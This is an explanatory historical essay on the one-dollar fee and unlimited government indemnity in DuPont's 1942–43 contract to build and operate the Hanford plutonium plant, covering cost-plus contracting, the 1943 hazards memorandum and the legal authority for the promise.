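# Indemnity and nominal-fee terms in Manhattan Project operating contracts

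## What did it mean to run a government plant under contract in 1942?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army ran it through a branch of its Corps of Engineers called the Manhattan District, which General Leslie Groves took over in September 1942. The government owned the main plants and laboratories, but companies and universities operated them under contract. Soldiers and civil servants did little of the manufacturing.

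One of those contractors was DuPont, a chemical and explosives company from Wilmington, Delaware. In December 1942 it agreed to design, build and operate a plutonium plant, later built at Hanford in Washington State, for a fee of one dollar. In return, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, a short official history, the government indemnified the company, promising to pay any losses or liabilities it might incur. Only some of these terms were ordinary for wartime.

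### Why the Army hired companies

Before the war the Army made some munitions in its own arsenals, but nowhere near enough for a large war. *An Act To expedite the strengthening of the national defense* (1940) authorised the Secretary of War to build new plants and to run them either with government personnel or through "selected qualified commercial manufacturers" under contract. The second arrangement is now called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. In July 1940, the same month the Act passed, the Army's Ordnance Department signed its first such contract, with DuPont.

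During the First World War, DuPont built and operated five explosives facilities for the federal government. The hardest was Old Hickory, near Nashville, where by the end of the war the company had built a town for 30,000 workers and a plant that could make 900,000 pounds of smokeless powder a day. So when Groves looked for an industrial partner in 1942, both sides already knew the general form of the deal, although the product was unfamiliar.

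Groves did have another offer. During two visits in October 1942, several physicists working on plutonium production at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the Met Lab) told him that they could design and build the plant themselves if he gave them fifty to one hundred junior engineers and draftsmen. A private company, or possibly the Civil Service, could then operate it. Groves thought this absurd. In a passage of his memoir that the blog Isegoria reprints, he points out that the plant's construction force peaked at forty-five thousand. That is hindsight, since nobody had hired those workers when the physicists made their proposal, but it explains what he was buying from DuPont. The company routinely designed and built its own factories, and it already had the engineers, purchasing staff and managers that a new government bureau would have had to recruit in the middle of a war.

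### Who owned what, and who decided

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant, the government owns the site, the buildings, the materials and the product. At Hanford it also took all patent rights arising from the project. The operator, a company or university, supplies management and staff.

The staff normally worked for the operator, not the Army. In *United States Cartridge Co. v. Powell*, the company made small-arms ammunition for the government at a wartime plant in St. Louis, under the supervision of the Ordnance Department. Members of the plant's safety department sued the company for overtime pay, and the pleadings on both sides accepted that it was their employer. An operator could therefore be sued over events at a plant it did not own.

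The clearest account of how much the operator decided comes from two decades later. James Ramey was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that inherited the Manhattan District's plants in 1947. In *Economy in Government Contracting*, he wrote that the agency settled "what" to do and the contractor settled "how", and he compared the two to a board of directors and its manager. The agency controlled spending fairly tightly, approving most subcontracts above $10,000 and any salary above $25,000. Ramey traced the concept in part to the Manhattan District, but he was describing the 1960s, and some of those controls may not have applied in 1942. DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work from the start. Groves welcomed that, and the Met Lab scientists ended up in a subordinate role.

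### What Oak Ridge and Hanford were for

The project pursued two materials for a bomb, and each of its big production sites served mainly one of them.

Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was mainly a uranium site. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) explains that uranium-235, the form that splits readily and can sustain a chain reaction, makes up only about 1 part in 140 of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions and differs only slightly in weight, so separating the two took enormous plants.

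Hanford was built to make plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature. A reactor (then called a "pile") turns a little of its uranium-238 into plutonium, and a chemical plant then extracts the plutonium from the intensely radioactive remainder. DuPont built a smaller reactor, the X-10, at Oak Ridge, and then the full-scale reactors and separation plants at Hanford, where the construction camp could hold 51,000 people. *How to Make a Buck*, a Time article on DuPont's later work for the AEC, put the cost of the plant at $350 million.

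When DuPont agreed to these terms, no engineer could honestly have named a price for the plant. Groves issued the company's letter of intent on 1 December 1942. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the first experimental demonstration of the plant's process took place the next day. Even after that, the experimental reactor had made too little plutonium for chemists to recover a tangible amount. DuPont's own reviewers thought regular production in 1945 possible but unlikely.

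### Paying for the work

A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract deals with that difficulty. The government repays the contractor's allowable costs, whatever they turn out to be, and adds a fee the two sides set in advance. Allowable costs are those that the contract and the government's contracting officer accept as part of the job.

Suppose both sides expect a plant to cost $10 million. The table shows what the company keeps under three kinds of contract if the actual cost is lower, the same, or higher.

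| Actual cost | Fixed price of $10.4 million | Cost plus a fixed fee of $400,000 | Cost plus 4 per cent of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $1.4 million profit | $400,000 | $360,000 |
| $10 million | $400,000 profit | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $13 million | $2.6 million loss | $400,000 | $520,000 |

A fixed price gives the company every reason to economise, but a bad estimate can ruin it. The terms in the last column have the opposite fault, because the company earns more by spending more.

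The government had learned about that fault in the First World War. Many firms refused to bid a lump sum for war work, and those that did often padded the price against surprises. *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts* (Roser, 1984), a thesis by an Air Force lawyer, describes how the percentage contract won over reluctant contractors and sped up production, while costs soared. As early as July 1917, a conference of several departments concluded that under a percentage contract the interests of the government and the contractor were "inevitably opposed". Congress banned the form for federal housing work in 1918. Between the wars it considered roughly 200 bills and resolutions to limit war profits, and a Senate committee under Gerald Nye held well-publicised hearings on the munitions industry. In the 1940 Act Congress prohibited percentage contracts for the Army's new plants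 but expressly allowed fixed fees. It repeated the ban after Pearl Harbor.

The fixed fee then became standard in wartime contracting. It covered almost three-quarters of the Navy's wartime construction contracts by value, according to a history in the Navy Department Library. A fixed fee removes the reward for running up costs but offers no reward for cutting them, which Ramey conceded was true of every contract of this type, including the AEC's. Time reported during the war that the Navy was returning to competitive bids and fixed prices for this reason, having given them up at the outset because it needed large orders quickly and did not know how to price them.

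DuPont's Hanford contract took this form, but with an unusual fee of one dollar. Roser notes that legislation in 1940 capped fixed fees at six or seven per cent of estimated cost. On a $350 million job, the maximum fee would have been between $21 million and $24.5 million. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because actual fees could be below the cap, which applied to estimates rather than final bills. DuPont's fee was nominal, meaning it was too small to count as a return on the work. The government covered the costs, including the salaries of the company's people on the project, so DuPont did not have to pay for any of it.

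Full contracts took months to write, so during the war the Army often had companies start work under a short binding agreement called a letter contract. In a typical case, the Harshaw Chemical Company of Cleveland had a letter contract dated 5 January 1944 and a full contract dated 27 May, according to papers published by the NRC, the present US nuclear regulator. DuPont likewise began under a letter of intent, which was later replaced by a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. A company that wanted protection during those first months had to get it written into the letter.

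### Paying for harm

None of this settles who pays when the plant hurts somebody. In 1942 the answer depended first on who the injured person was.

An injured worker usually sought benefits through workers' compensation. Under these state laws, the employer or its insurer pays set benefits for an injury at work regardless of fault, and in exchange the worker generally gives up the right to sue the employer. The system works fairly well for a fall from scaffolding, but much less well for a disease that appears twenty years after the exposure and may have another cause.

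A neighbour has made no such exchange and can sue for the full loss. The neighbour usually has to show that the operator was careless, or that the activity was so dangerous that the law holds even a careful operator responsible, as courts in many states did with blasting. Either way, the neighbour must also prove that the plant caused the injury.

If fumes from the plant made a farmer living outside the fence ill, he could sue the operator. If a court awarded him $50,000, the operator would have to pay it out of its own funds unless a special arrangement provided otherwise.

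If the operator has liability insurance, the insurer pays claims up to the policy's limit. On a $50,000 claim, a policy with a $20,000 limit leaves the operator to pay $30,000. The insurer charges a premium for its share of the risk, based on past losses on similar policies. In 1942 there were no similar policies or past losses on which to base a premium for a plutonium plant.

If the government has indemnified the operator, the farmer still sues the same company, proves the same facts and wins the same $50,000. The government then reimburses the operator or pays the award for it. In that respect, an indemnity is like an insurance policy that the government writes without charging a premium, and it can go far beyond any limit a commercial insurer would accept. How far it goes, and whether it covers the operator's legal bills, depends on its wording. Contracts often pair it with a promise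 to "hold harmless", which means that the protected party will not bear liability for the events the contract lists.

Under an indemnity, taxpayers cover the operator's liability to the farmer. If the law instead makes the operator immune, the court dismisses the farmer's claim, and he bears the loss unless a statute gives him another source of payment.

A citizen can sue the United States only where Congress has consented, and Congress gave no general consent to suits over negligence by federal employees until 1946. The private operator was therefore the obvious defendant for a farmer near a government plant in 1942, which is a large part of why an indemnity was worth having.

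A cost-plus contract does not automatically cover harm, because damages and insurance premiums may not be allowable costs. Roser cites a case from the First World War, *Fred T. Ley & Co. v. United States*, in which a contractor had bought public liability insurance that the contracting officer had neither required nor approved. The court refused to treat the premiums as part of the cost of construction, so the contractor could not recover them. A careful operator would want the contract to deal with claims explicitly. *Contract AT(29-1)-1106*, a later AEC operating agreement, has separate articles on allowable costs and the fee, on insurance, and on litigation and claims.

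Who pays for the work, who profits from it and who pays for the harm it causes are three separate questions. An operator with a large fee could also have full indemnity, and one working for a dollar could have none. At Hanford the government paid for the work and agreed to pay for the harm, and DuPont took no profit.

### Main dates, 1942 to 1946

Most of the dates below come from the Department of Energy's history. The date work began on the B Reactor comes from Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, a guide to the company's papers.

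- **August 1942:** Arthur Compton, director of the Met Lab, suggests bringing in DuPont to help with a pilot plant for separating plutonium.
- **September to October 1942:** Groves takes charge of the Manhattan District and within three weeks has DuPont on board for the pilot work.
- **31 October 1942:** Groves presses DuPont to take on the full-scale plutonium project.
- **10 November 1942:** Groves and Compton meet DuPont's executives in Wilmington, who rate the odds of success as poor but do not withdraw.
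- **1 December 1942:** Groves issues the letter of intent.
- **October 1943:** DuPont begins building the B Reactor, the first full-scale production reactor at Hanford.
- **July and August 1945:** The Army uses Hanford plutonium in the Trinity test and in the bomb it drops on Nagasaki.
- **September 1945:** DuPont asks Groves to find another operator and promises to stay until 31 October 1946.
- **September 1946:** General Electric takes over Hanford.

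## Why did DuPont ask for one dollar and full protection?

In August and September 1942, DuPont lent chemical engineers to the University of Chicago for a job the Army described only as of great military importance. On 3 October it agreed to help design a small plant for recovering plutonium, still without knowing how the material would be made or why the government wanted it. This account comes from the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a joint statement prepared by the government, the university and the company in September 1943, shortly before DuPont signed its formal contract.

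### From the first request to the formal contract

On 31 October Groves asked DuPont to take on the whole job. According to the Department of Energy, he told its executives that no other firm could do it and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves recalls arguing that the enemy might soon have plutonium or uranium-235, that the only known defence against an atomic weapon was fear of retaliation in kind, and that a bomb ready in time would shorten the war and prevent tens of thousands of American casualties.

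The executives answered that, even in their own field, they would not design a large plant without first doing long laboratory research and then running a small plant. Groves concedes that nylon was simple compared with what he was asking for, in the memoir excerpted in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025).

DuPont sent a review team to Chicago in early November. After three days the team reported "obvious grave difficulties but no apparent fatal obstacles", provided that experiments not yet run turned out well. At the Wilmington meeting on 10 November, Groves assured Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, that Roosevelt considered the project of the utmost importance.

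DuPont had learned in Chicago that researchers were working on two other routes to a bomb material. It suggested that the government compare all three before committing itself to plutonium, which a company chasing the contract would hardly have done. The government set up a committee of five to make the comparison and borrowed three of its members from DuPont. Gosling describes those appointments as one of Groves's ways of drawing the company further in. That and DuPont's having suggested the comparison could both be true.

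Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont chemical engineer who travelled with the committee, was passing through Chicago on 2 December, and Compton invited him to watch the first chain reaction. He did not see it as decisive. He recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* that the physicists would have found some way to try again if the experiment had failed.

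Groves had issued his letter of intent the day before. Carpenter replied that DuPont wanted no fee or profit and wanted to be certain it would receive no patent rights. Groves recalls that the company immediately accepted a new letter containing those terms. This probably explains why the agreement has two dates: Groves issued a letter on 1 December, and DuPont signed one on 21 December. According to the parties' joint account, the government had by then received the committee's report and asked DuPont again, and had insisted when DuPont repeated its reluctance.

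DuPont's board also had to approve. In Groves's account, the directors found papers face down in front of them, and Carpenter warned them that the project could badly damage or nearly destroy the company. He said anyone who wished could read the papers before voting, but nobody turned them over.

In 1965 the writer Stephane Groueff asked Carpenter about the scene, but Carpenter could not confirm it. "We don't usually go into dramatics of that sort," he said, though he allowed that Groves might be right (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Walter S. Carpenter’s Interview*). He did think he had used the word "catastrophic". About nine people on the executive committee knew the details and made the decision. The full board of thirty ratified it without further discussion, which Carpenter admitted a board of that size tends to do when it trusts its officers.

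The formal contract took until the autumn of 1943. For secrecy, its drafters left out the product, site, process and raw materials or referred to them in code. A top secret letter of 6 November 1943, which Hagley holds with the contract, supplied the real meanings. Hagley's inventory also lists a memorandum on the negotiations, but it went to the company secretary's vault and is missing from the collection. Accounts of the bargaining therefore rely heavily on the joint memorandum and on what the participants remembered decades later.

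### The dangers, as the parties recorded them

By September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, all of it by a laboratory method that Hanford would not use. The plant was supposed to make about a pound, or 250,000 times as much, every day. DuPont would normally have built several plants of increasing size before one this large. Instead, it had to design the full-scale plant while it was still building a small one.

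The plan was for three reactors of 250,000 kilowatts each, cooled by water from the Columbia River. Each reactor needed about 30,000 gallons a minute. But water absorbs the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so the designers could allow only about 400 gallons inside a reactor at any moment. All of that water would be replaced in less than a second.

The memorandum works through what would happen if the water stopped, the control rods jammed and every automatic shutdown device failed:

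1. Water in the central tubes starts to boil within three seconds.
2. Steam pushes the remaining liquid water out of the tubes. With less water to absorb neutrons, the reaction speeds up and boils still more water.
3. About five seconds after the central tubes empty, the outermost ones are empty too.
4. The aluminium tubes melt, then the uranium melts, and finally both metals boil and burst the reactor apart.
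5. The uranium vapour catches fire in the air and becomes a cloud of radioactive smoke, which kills or injures people until it has spread out enough to be harmless.

A steam explosion of the right size could interrupt this sequence by knocking the uranium and graphite out of the arrangement the reaction depended on. Experiments also suggested that the reaction would slow as the uranium got hotter, so the temperature would level off before the metal melted. The parties believed this but did not treat it as certain.

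It also would not have removed the danger. The thin aluminium jackets around the uranium would melt at about 1,200°F, far below uranium's melting point, exposing hot uranium, which burns in air. A fire in even a small part of a reactor's 200 tons of uranium was sure to ignite its 1,500 tons of graphite.

DuPont planned safety rods that would enter the reactor in a second and a half, two sets of pumps with independent power, and emergency reservoirs. The government chose a site with no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty miles of the operating area. Still, the parties wrote that "no precautions will guarantee safety".

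They also recorded long-term dangers. Workers could not see or feel the radiation, and scientists knew very little about how neutrons affected the body. At full capacity the plant would produce 25 million gallons of radioactive waste a year, which the operator could not release into the river or the ground and would have to store indefinitely.

DuPont had done none of the research behind the process and depended on the University of Chicago for the science. The university refused to guarantee that the plant would work or that it would not hurt anyone. An error in the university's physics could have ruined DuPont if the company had no protection.

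But DuPont cannot have had the three-second accident in mind when it first asked for protection. In November 1942 the Chicago scientists preferred to cool the reactors with helium. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account of 1945, DuPont at first accepted the helium design and chose water only after further study. The memorandum includes a warning that it describes the project after nine months of work, not as it stood at the beginning.

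The general fear of a reactor accident already existed in 1942. Groves recalls that reactor theory allowed for a runaway reaction, which could spread radioactive material over a wide area on the wind. Later work described in detail how this might happen in the plant DuPont was building.

DuPont also had good reason to want all this on paper. If people later sued the company or accused it of pushing its way into the bomb business, it could produce a statement in which the government agreed that the work was extremely dangerous and that DuPont had been reluctant to do it. In the passages about its reluctance, DuPont is partly making its own case. That does not make the technical content wrong, and the university had to agree to that content too. The published copy has blank signature lines, although its text refers to the signatures of all three parties.

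### Why refuse a profit?

In the 1965 interview, Carpenter said the one-dollar fee was "not entirely unselfish on our part". After the First World War, critics had accused DuPont and other suppliers of stirring up war to profit from it. Carpenter thought this accusation silly, because war disrupts a company's ordinary business, but he expected people might make it again.

The Department of Energy's historians give the same reason and repeat the critics' name for the company, "merchants of death". The Senate's Nye hearings had taken place less than a decade before Groves came to Wilmington. It is reasonable to guess that the hearings themselves influenced the one-dollar fee, though Carpenter did not mention them when he explained it.

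Carpenter's explanation warrants some caution because he gave it more than twenty years after the event, and he began by joking that he had trouble remembering what he did yesterday. It is still believable, partly because it flatters him less than an appeal to patriotism alone would have.

The size of the job also helps explain the one-dollar fee. The wartime cap would have allowed a fee of more than $20 million. After the war, anyone who already thought of DuPont as a war profiteer could easily have attacked the company for taking that much money to help build an atomic bomb.

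Carpenter and Greenewalt also cited patriotism. Carpenter said it seemed "unthinkable" to refuse, and Greenewalt described the work as a patriotic duty once the company had the President's assurance of its importance. Groves believed that the prospect of shortening the war had persuaded them. There is no reason to doubt these motives, but they explain why DuPont took the job better than they explain why it refused a fee, since a company can do its duty and still accept normal payment.

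A different explanation is that DuPont wanted to avoid more trouble with the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers. A company facing monopoly charges might well prefer not to earn a large profit or acquire patents in a new industry that the government had paid to create.

Some facts suggest this. The Department of Energy's notes on sources mention a file on DuPont's "wartime troubles with the Department of Justice" among the Manhattan District's records. The American Institute of Physics' catalogue entry *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Company records (Series II)* describes papers from Carpenter's presidency about the company's close association with General Motors and the antitrust suit that followed.

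In 1950, Time reported that DuPont was reluctant to take on another atomic plant partly because it did not want to give arguments to the officials behind three suits aimed at breaking up the company. This is the most explicit link between antitrust pressure and DuPont's atomic work, but it is a magazine's view of a different decision, under a different president. Nothing in this evidence connects the Justice Department to the 1942 fee, and Carpenter did not mention the department when he explained the dollar. He may have had antitrust in mind, but the case for it is weak.

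None of these reasons explains why the fee was a dollar when DuPont had asked for no fee. Groves writes in another passage of the memoir, reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), that the contract provided for a dollar "for purely legal reasons". The usual reason for a token payment is that courts enforce a promise only if each side gives something in return. The government's promise to repay DuPont's costs would probably have satisfied that rule, so lawyers may have added the dollar as a precaution.

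A company can also make money on a contract with no real fee if the customer pays it too much for overheads. According to Smyth, the Hanford contract dealt with this by having the government repay some costs directly and give DuPont allowances for its administrative and general expenses, which certified public accountants would audit. DuPont had to return whatever it did not spend. If the accounting worked as intended, the company gave up its profit.

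### Was the dollar the price of the protection?

The Department of Energy's historians say DuPont received the protection "in return" for giving up profit and patents. Participants described the arrangement in different ways.

Groves writes that DuPont needed the protection because the work was hazardous. It could not buy insurance, he explains, because insurers spread large risks by sharing them with other insurers, and too many people would have had to know what the plant did. Even with full disclosure, he thought, no group of insurers could have written the policy, because nobody could estimate how likely an accident was, how much damage it would do, or how many years might pass before an injury appeared. He and his colleagues often thought of the workers who had painted luminous watch dials during the First World War, whose illnesses took many years to show.

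He may have slightly overstated the difficulty when he called normal insurance impossible. Hagley's collection includes a "Traveller's Insurance policy" that applied to both of DuPont's Manhattan Project contracts and had nine endorsements. It may have covered only everyday risks, and any commercial policy seems very unlikely to have covered the smoke cloud.

In 1945, seventeen years before Groves published his memoir, Smyth gave the same reason, so the explanation was not a late invention. He wrote that DuPont insisted on taking no profit and no patents, but asked for the greatest possible protection because the field was unknown and nobody could predict the hazards.

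Carpenter came closer to connecting the one-dollar fee with the indemnity. After explaining the fee, he turned to the possible losses and added that "this could have some bearing on the basis on which we entered into it". He may have meant that giving up profit put DuPont in a better position to ask for protection, but the transcript is too loose to be sure. He was clearer about the danger, which "could have wiped out the entire company", and he remembered the government as very glad to take the risk. That willingness suggests DuPont did not have to give up its profit to get protection.

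The best evidence that the fee and the protection were connected is in the 1943 memorandum. After describing the hazards, the parties wrote that DuPont was working "for national war effort reasons only" and that its resources "cannot justly be placed in jeopardy". They were arguing that it would be unfair to make a company risk everything it owns on a dangerous job from which it stands to gain nothing. The passage does not mention the fee, but this argument would have been much harder to make with a large one.

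DuPont had a separate reason for each term. Even with a fee of $20 million, it would have needed protection, because no such sum could make up for an accident that destroyed the company. It also feared another profiteering scandal, which would have been a reason to refuse the money even if it had somehow found adequate insurance.

DuPont had a separate and sufficient reason for each term. It wanted protection because the work was hazardous, and it asked for only one dollar mostly because of its reputation. Taking no profit also made it easier for officials to defend the unusually generous promise of protection, but the evidence doesn't show that DuPont accepted the dollar fee in exchange for that promise.

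A better test would be whether companies that kept an ordinary fee received similar protection. The government also indemnified the University of Chicago, according to the Department of Energy's *Authority Review Metal Fabrication Contractor Sites*, but this is weak evidence because a university was presumably not seeking a profit.

### Patents and an early exit

DuPont insisted on giving up patent rights as firmly as it insisted on the one-dollar fee. Patents would have let the company charge others for using its inventions, possibly long after the war, and critics could then fairly have said that it was collecting its real payment later.

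DuPont may have lost little at the time by giving up patent rights. Scientists in Chicago and elsewhere had discovered the basic processes, and nobody knew whether the plant would work. But DuPont's engineers were about to solve many practical problems in a new industry, and the company waived in advance any claim to what they might invent.

Carpenter also made it clear that DuPont did not intend to stay in atomic weapons after the war. When the company asked to be replaced in September 1945, Groves called the decision "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint". Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, pleaded with Carpenter to continue, but Carpenter politely declined.

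DuPont's departure is useful evidence about its motives because leaving meant a sacrifice that merely professing reluctance did not. By late 1945 the plant worked, the bomb was famous, and DuPont had more experience of making plutonium than any other company. If it had accepted the one-dollar fee to gain an early place in a profitable industry, this would have been the time to ask for better terms. General Electric, as Carpenter remembered it, was "very anxious" to take over. DuPont stayed out only until 1950, when it agreed to build another plant for the government, again for a dollar. Carpenter later remarked that the company had not gained very much by getting out.

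DuPont's plan to leave also affected the kind of protection it needed. If radiation injuries could take years to appear, some claims might arrive long after the company had handed over the plant, and an indemnity that ended with the contract would have been of limited use.

### The missing 33 cents

Groves writes that the government paid DuPont its whole fee of one dollar soon after Japan's surrender. Government auditors objected because the contract period had not yet run out, and DuPont had to give back 33 cents, which the company's officers found very funny.

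The 67-cent figure is plausible. About 32 months passed between DuPont's signature in December 1942 and Japan's surrender in August 1945. If DuPont earned 67 cents of its one-dollar fee in that time, the full period would have been about four years, ending in late 1946, and DuPont did leave in the autumn of that year.

Time gave a different account in 1950, reporting that the government had paid the dollar only the month before because the contract had taken so long to terminate. If that is right, DuPont could not have returned 33 cents of it in 1945.

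Both stories could be partly true. DuPont might have received the money in 1945, returned some or all of it after the audit, and collected the rest when the government closed the contract. But Groves mentions no later payment, and Time mentions no earlier one. Time was reporting recent news, while Groves was recalling events from long before, and Carpenter thought Groves made things sound "a little picturesque in spots". Without a payment voucher or the auditors' notice to settle the matter, the 33 cents is best treated as an anecdote.

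## What did the government promise, and by what authority?

The full Hanford contract, W-7412-eng-1, is dated 6 November 1943 but took effect from 3 October 1942, when DuPont first agreed to help with plutonium. The promise to protect the company is in Article XXXII, titled "Responsibility of Contractor – Contingencies". The text survives in extracts attached to Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985). The corporation was advising the Department of Energy on whether the department had authority to clean up private metal shops that had machined uranium during the war, and it used the wartime indemnities as part of its argument.

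### The wording of Article XXXII

In the article, the parties first agreed that DuPont would rely wholly on basic data and specifications from the government, or from third parties at the government's request. DuPont therefore took no responsibility for whether the data were right or for what happened when its engineers used them. If physicists at the University of Chicago, the most important third party, had got a figure wrong and a reactor had failed as a result, the government could not have argued that a competent engineering company should have caught the mistake.

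This disclaimer grew during the negotiations. In the letter contract of 1 December 1942, it covered only the War Department's own data and specifications. The final version also covered data from third parties and the results of using them.

The drafters then gave three reasons for protecting DuPont: it was doing the work for a fixed fee of one dollar, the work involved "unusual and unpredictable hazards", and conditions were abnormal. This connects the fee to the protection more directly than the hazards memorandum of September 1943 does. But the letter contract's promise of indemnity, as Aerospace Corporation quotes it, mentions only the hazards and the abnormal conditions, so the fee was added as a reason later. That sequence fits the view that DuPont got its protection because the work was dangerous and that the tiny fee then helped to justify it, but does not prove it, since the letter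 may have dealt with the fee in another clause.

The government promised to pay for all the work and agreed that DuPont would not be liable for any delay, failure, loss, expense or damage connected with it. This ruled out claims by the government itself, so it could not have sued DuPont to recover its money if the plant had opened two years late or had never made any plutonium. The contract's cover sheet estimates the cost of designing, building and equipping the plant at $329,407,203.

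An agreement between DuPont and the government could not take away anyone else's right to sue, so the government also promised to indemnify the company and hold it harmless. The drafters defined expenses to include the cost of litigation, and damage to include injuries, deaths and harm to property. The indemnity covered losses of any kind and "for any cause whatsoever" that arose from the work or were connected with it, even if DuPont's own employees were responsible. The article set no limit on the amount and no end date.

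The government also had to take over the defence of any claim or lawsuit against DuPont over its performance of the work, and to pay final judgments directly. It would pay settlements on the same basis if its contracting officer approved them. Direct payment matters because under an ordinary reimbursement clause, a company pays first and then asks for its money back, and a very large award could ruin it in the meantime.

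Control of the defence suited the Army as well. In a history of its own insurance programme, the Manhattan District (1947) described about twenty suits against its contractors in Tennessee. The claimants said they had occupational diseases and sued because the state's compensation law did not cover diseases caused by continued exposure. The District feared that testimony before a jury in open court would reveal secrets. In July 1946 it set up a board to examine each case and recommend whether to settle it, defend it, or let it go to trial on condition that the court kept classified information out. These suits did not concern Hanford, but they show the difficulty DuPont would have faced in running its own defence, since it might have been forbidden to use evidence that would have cleared it.

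### The exception for wilful misconduct

The government could withdraw its protection only if it established that "bad faith or wilful misconduct" by a corporate officer, acting within the scope of his authority and employment, had directly caused the loss. The article lists the officers who counted: the chairman of the board, the president, the vice presidents, the secretary and assistant secretaries, and the treasurer and assistant treasurers.

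Without some limit of this kind, the government would have had to pay even for deliberate wrongs by the people in charge, and DuPont could have hurt someone on purpose at public expense. But a company with thousands of workers on a secret construction site could not vouch for the honesty of each one. The drafters therefore applied the limit only to people at the top of the company, who were few and whose decisions could fairly count as DuPont's own.

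The wording strongly favoured DuPont. Ordinary carelessness by a listed officer would not have been enough for DuPont to lose its protection, and the company could also have relied on the word "directly". If a vice president had lied to the Army about a test, and months later a supervisor who knew nothing of the lie had made a mistake that wrecked a reactor, DuPont could have argued that the supervisor's mistake was the direct cause. The government would then have had to prove otherwise.

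It would also have been awkward for the government to refuse to pay. It had promised to defend DuPont in court, which would usually mean arguing that the company had done nothing wrong. To avoid paying, it would then have had to prove that one of the company's senior officers had behaved dishonestly.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the exception applied to the duties to defend suits and pay judgments. The exception is attached to the general promise of indemnity, and those duties come after it as separate promises with no exception of their own. DuPont's lawyers could have argued that the government had to pay a judgment whatever an officer had done. The government's lawyers would have answered that the parties could not have meant to create an exception and then make it useless. The government's reading seems the better one.

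It is unknown whether the letter contract of December 1942 contained the exception. Aerospace Corporation quotes the letter's indemnity only as far as losses arising out of or connected with the work, stopping where the final contract goes on to mention employees and officers. The letter did not set out finished terms, but promised that "suitable provisions will be incorporated in the contract", which left room to negotiate an exception later.

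When DuPont accepted the exception matters less because the final contract applied retroactively to October 1942. Even if DuPont had accepted it only in 1943, the exception would have covered the company's earlier conduct. DuPont had also started building the first Hanford reactor only the month before the final contract, so the worst accidents were not yet possible there.

### Four invented cases

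Suppose a Hanford technician leaves a valve in the wrong position, and radioactive gas drifts over the fence and makes a farmer ill. The farmer wins $50,000 from DuPont, because the law holds employers responsible for their employees' carelessness at work. The technician is not a corporate officer, so the exception does not apply, and the government defends the suit and pays the farmer.

Now suppose the plant manager knew about the leak and kept the plant running for another week to meet a production target. That is far worse conduct, but the result for DuPont is the same because plant managers are not on the list. Even the general manager of a DuPont department would count only if he also held one of the listed titles. The article protects the company, however, and makes no promise to the manager. If the farmer sued him personally, nothing in it would clearly cover him.

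Deliberate concealment by a director is harder to judge. A director might learn that the safety rods tend to jam and suppress the report, and a reactor might later burn because the rods jammed. The list includes the chairman of the board but not its ordinary members. If the director is also a vice president, the government may be able to use the exception, but it must prove that he acted in bad faith and within his authority, and that his silence directly caused the fire.

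If the government succeeds, DuPont has to pay the farmer itself. The farmer keeps his judgment but depends on the company's assets, which thousands of other people may also be claiming after a large accident. The exception is meant to punish a dishonest company, but it could leave the company's victims with less money.

The last case is a man who breathes contaminated dust in 1945 and falls ill in 1965. If he was a neighbour and wins a suit against DuPont, the government still has to pay, since the article has no closing date. Winning would be difficult, because a court might rule that he had sued too late, and he would have to show that the dust had caused an illness that unexposed people also get. If he was a DuPont worker, he would normally have given up the right to sue and would depend on workers' compensation and a special benefit plan. The benefit plan ended ten years after the work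 did, so DuPont's protection could last longer than the worker's.

### Why the promise needed special authority

In peacetime an Army officer could not lawfully have signed Article XXXII. The Antideficiency Act, passed in 1870 and tightened in 1905 and 1906, barred officials from committing the government to future payments beyond what Congress had appropriated, unless a law authorised the contract. An official who broke the rule could lose his post and go to prison.

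The Army could comply in the ordinary way for the plant itself. The contract's cover sheet gives the construction estimate and roughly $45 million for the first year of operation. It also lists the funds that would cover the cost, with a statement that their balances were large enough.

Nobody could have made such a statement about the indemnity. If the Army had $400 million available and a reactor accident caused $1 billion of damage, the contract would have committed the government to pay far more than Congress had provided. Even if an accident was unlikely, an official breaks the rule by signing a commitment that may exceed the available money, whether or not the government ever has to pay.

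Section 201 of the First War Powers Act, passed in December 1941, offered a way around this. It allowed the President to let departments make contracts without regard to the laws on making, performing, amending or modifying them, whenever he thought this would help the war effort. The same section kept the ban on paying contractors a percentage of their costs, so the government could offer DuPont unlimited protection but not a fee of four per cent of its costs.

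The DuPont contract used this power explicitly. A separate article, Article XXXV, recorded a finding by the Secretary of War that the contract would help the war effort, because DuPont would otherwise have been unwilling to assume the risks or do the work. It then stated that the government would carry out its promises regardless of other laws on contracts. The legal case therefore rested partly on DuPont's reluctance, since the Secretary would have had no basis for the finding if the company had been eager to build the plant on normal terms.

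Section 201 removed the obstacle in the Antideficiency Act, though this is less obvious, because the Act could be read as a law about spending, unaffected by permission to ignore the laws on contracts. But the Act made an exception for contracts that another law authorised, and section 201 was such a law.

A further difficulty was that Roosevelt, in Executive Order 9001 of 27 December 1941, had delegated his powers to the War Department and other agencies only within the limits of the amounts appropriated. An official who relied on the order alone would have had trouble justifying an unlimited promise. Groves was in a weaker position still. The Manhattan District traces the delegation from the President to the Secretary of War, then to the Under Secretary, and to Groves only on 17 April 1944, five months after the date of the DuPont contract.

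In his memoir, quoted on Isegoria, Groves recalls that DuPont asked for a letter to Roosevelt explaining why the United States was taking responsibility for the unusual hazards. Vannevar Bush, who headed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, sent it. Roosevelt initialed the letter to show his approval, and DuPont received a photographic copy.

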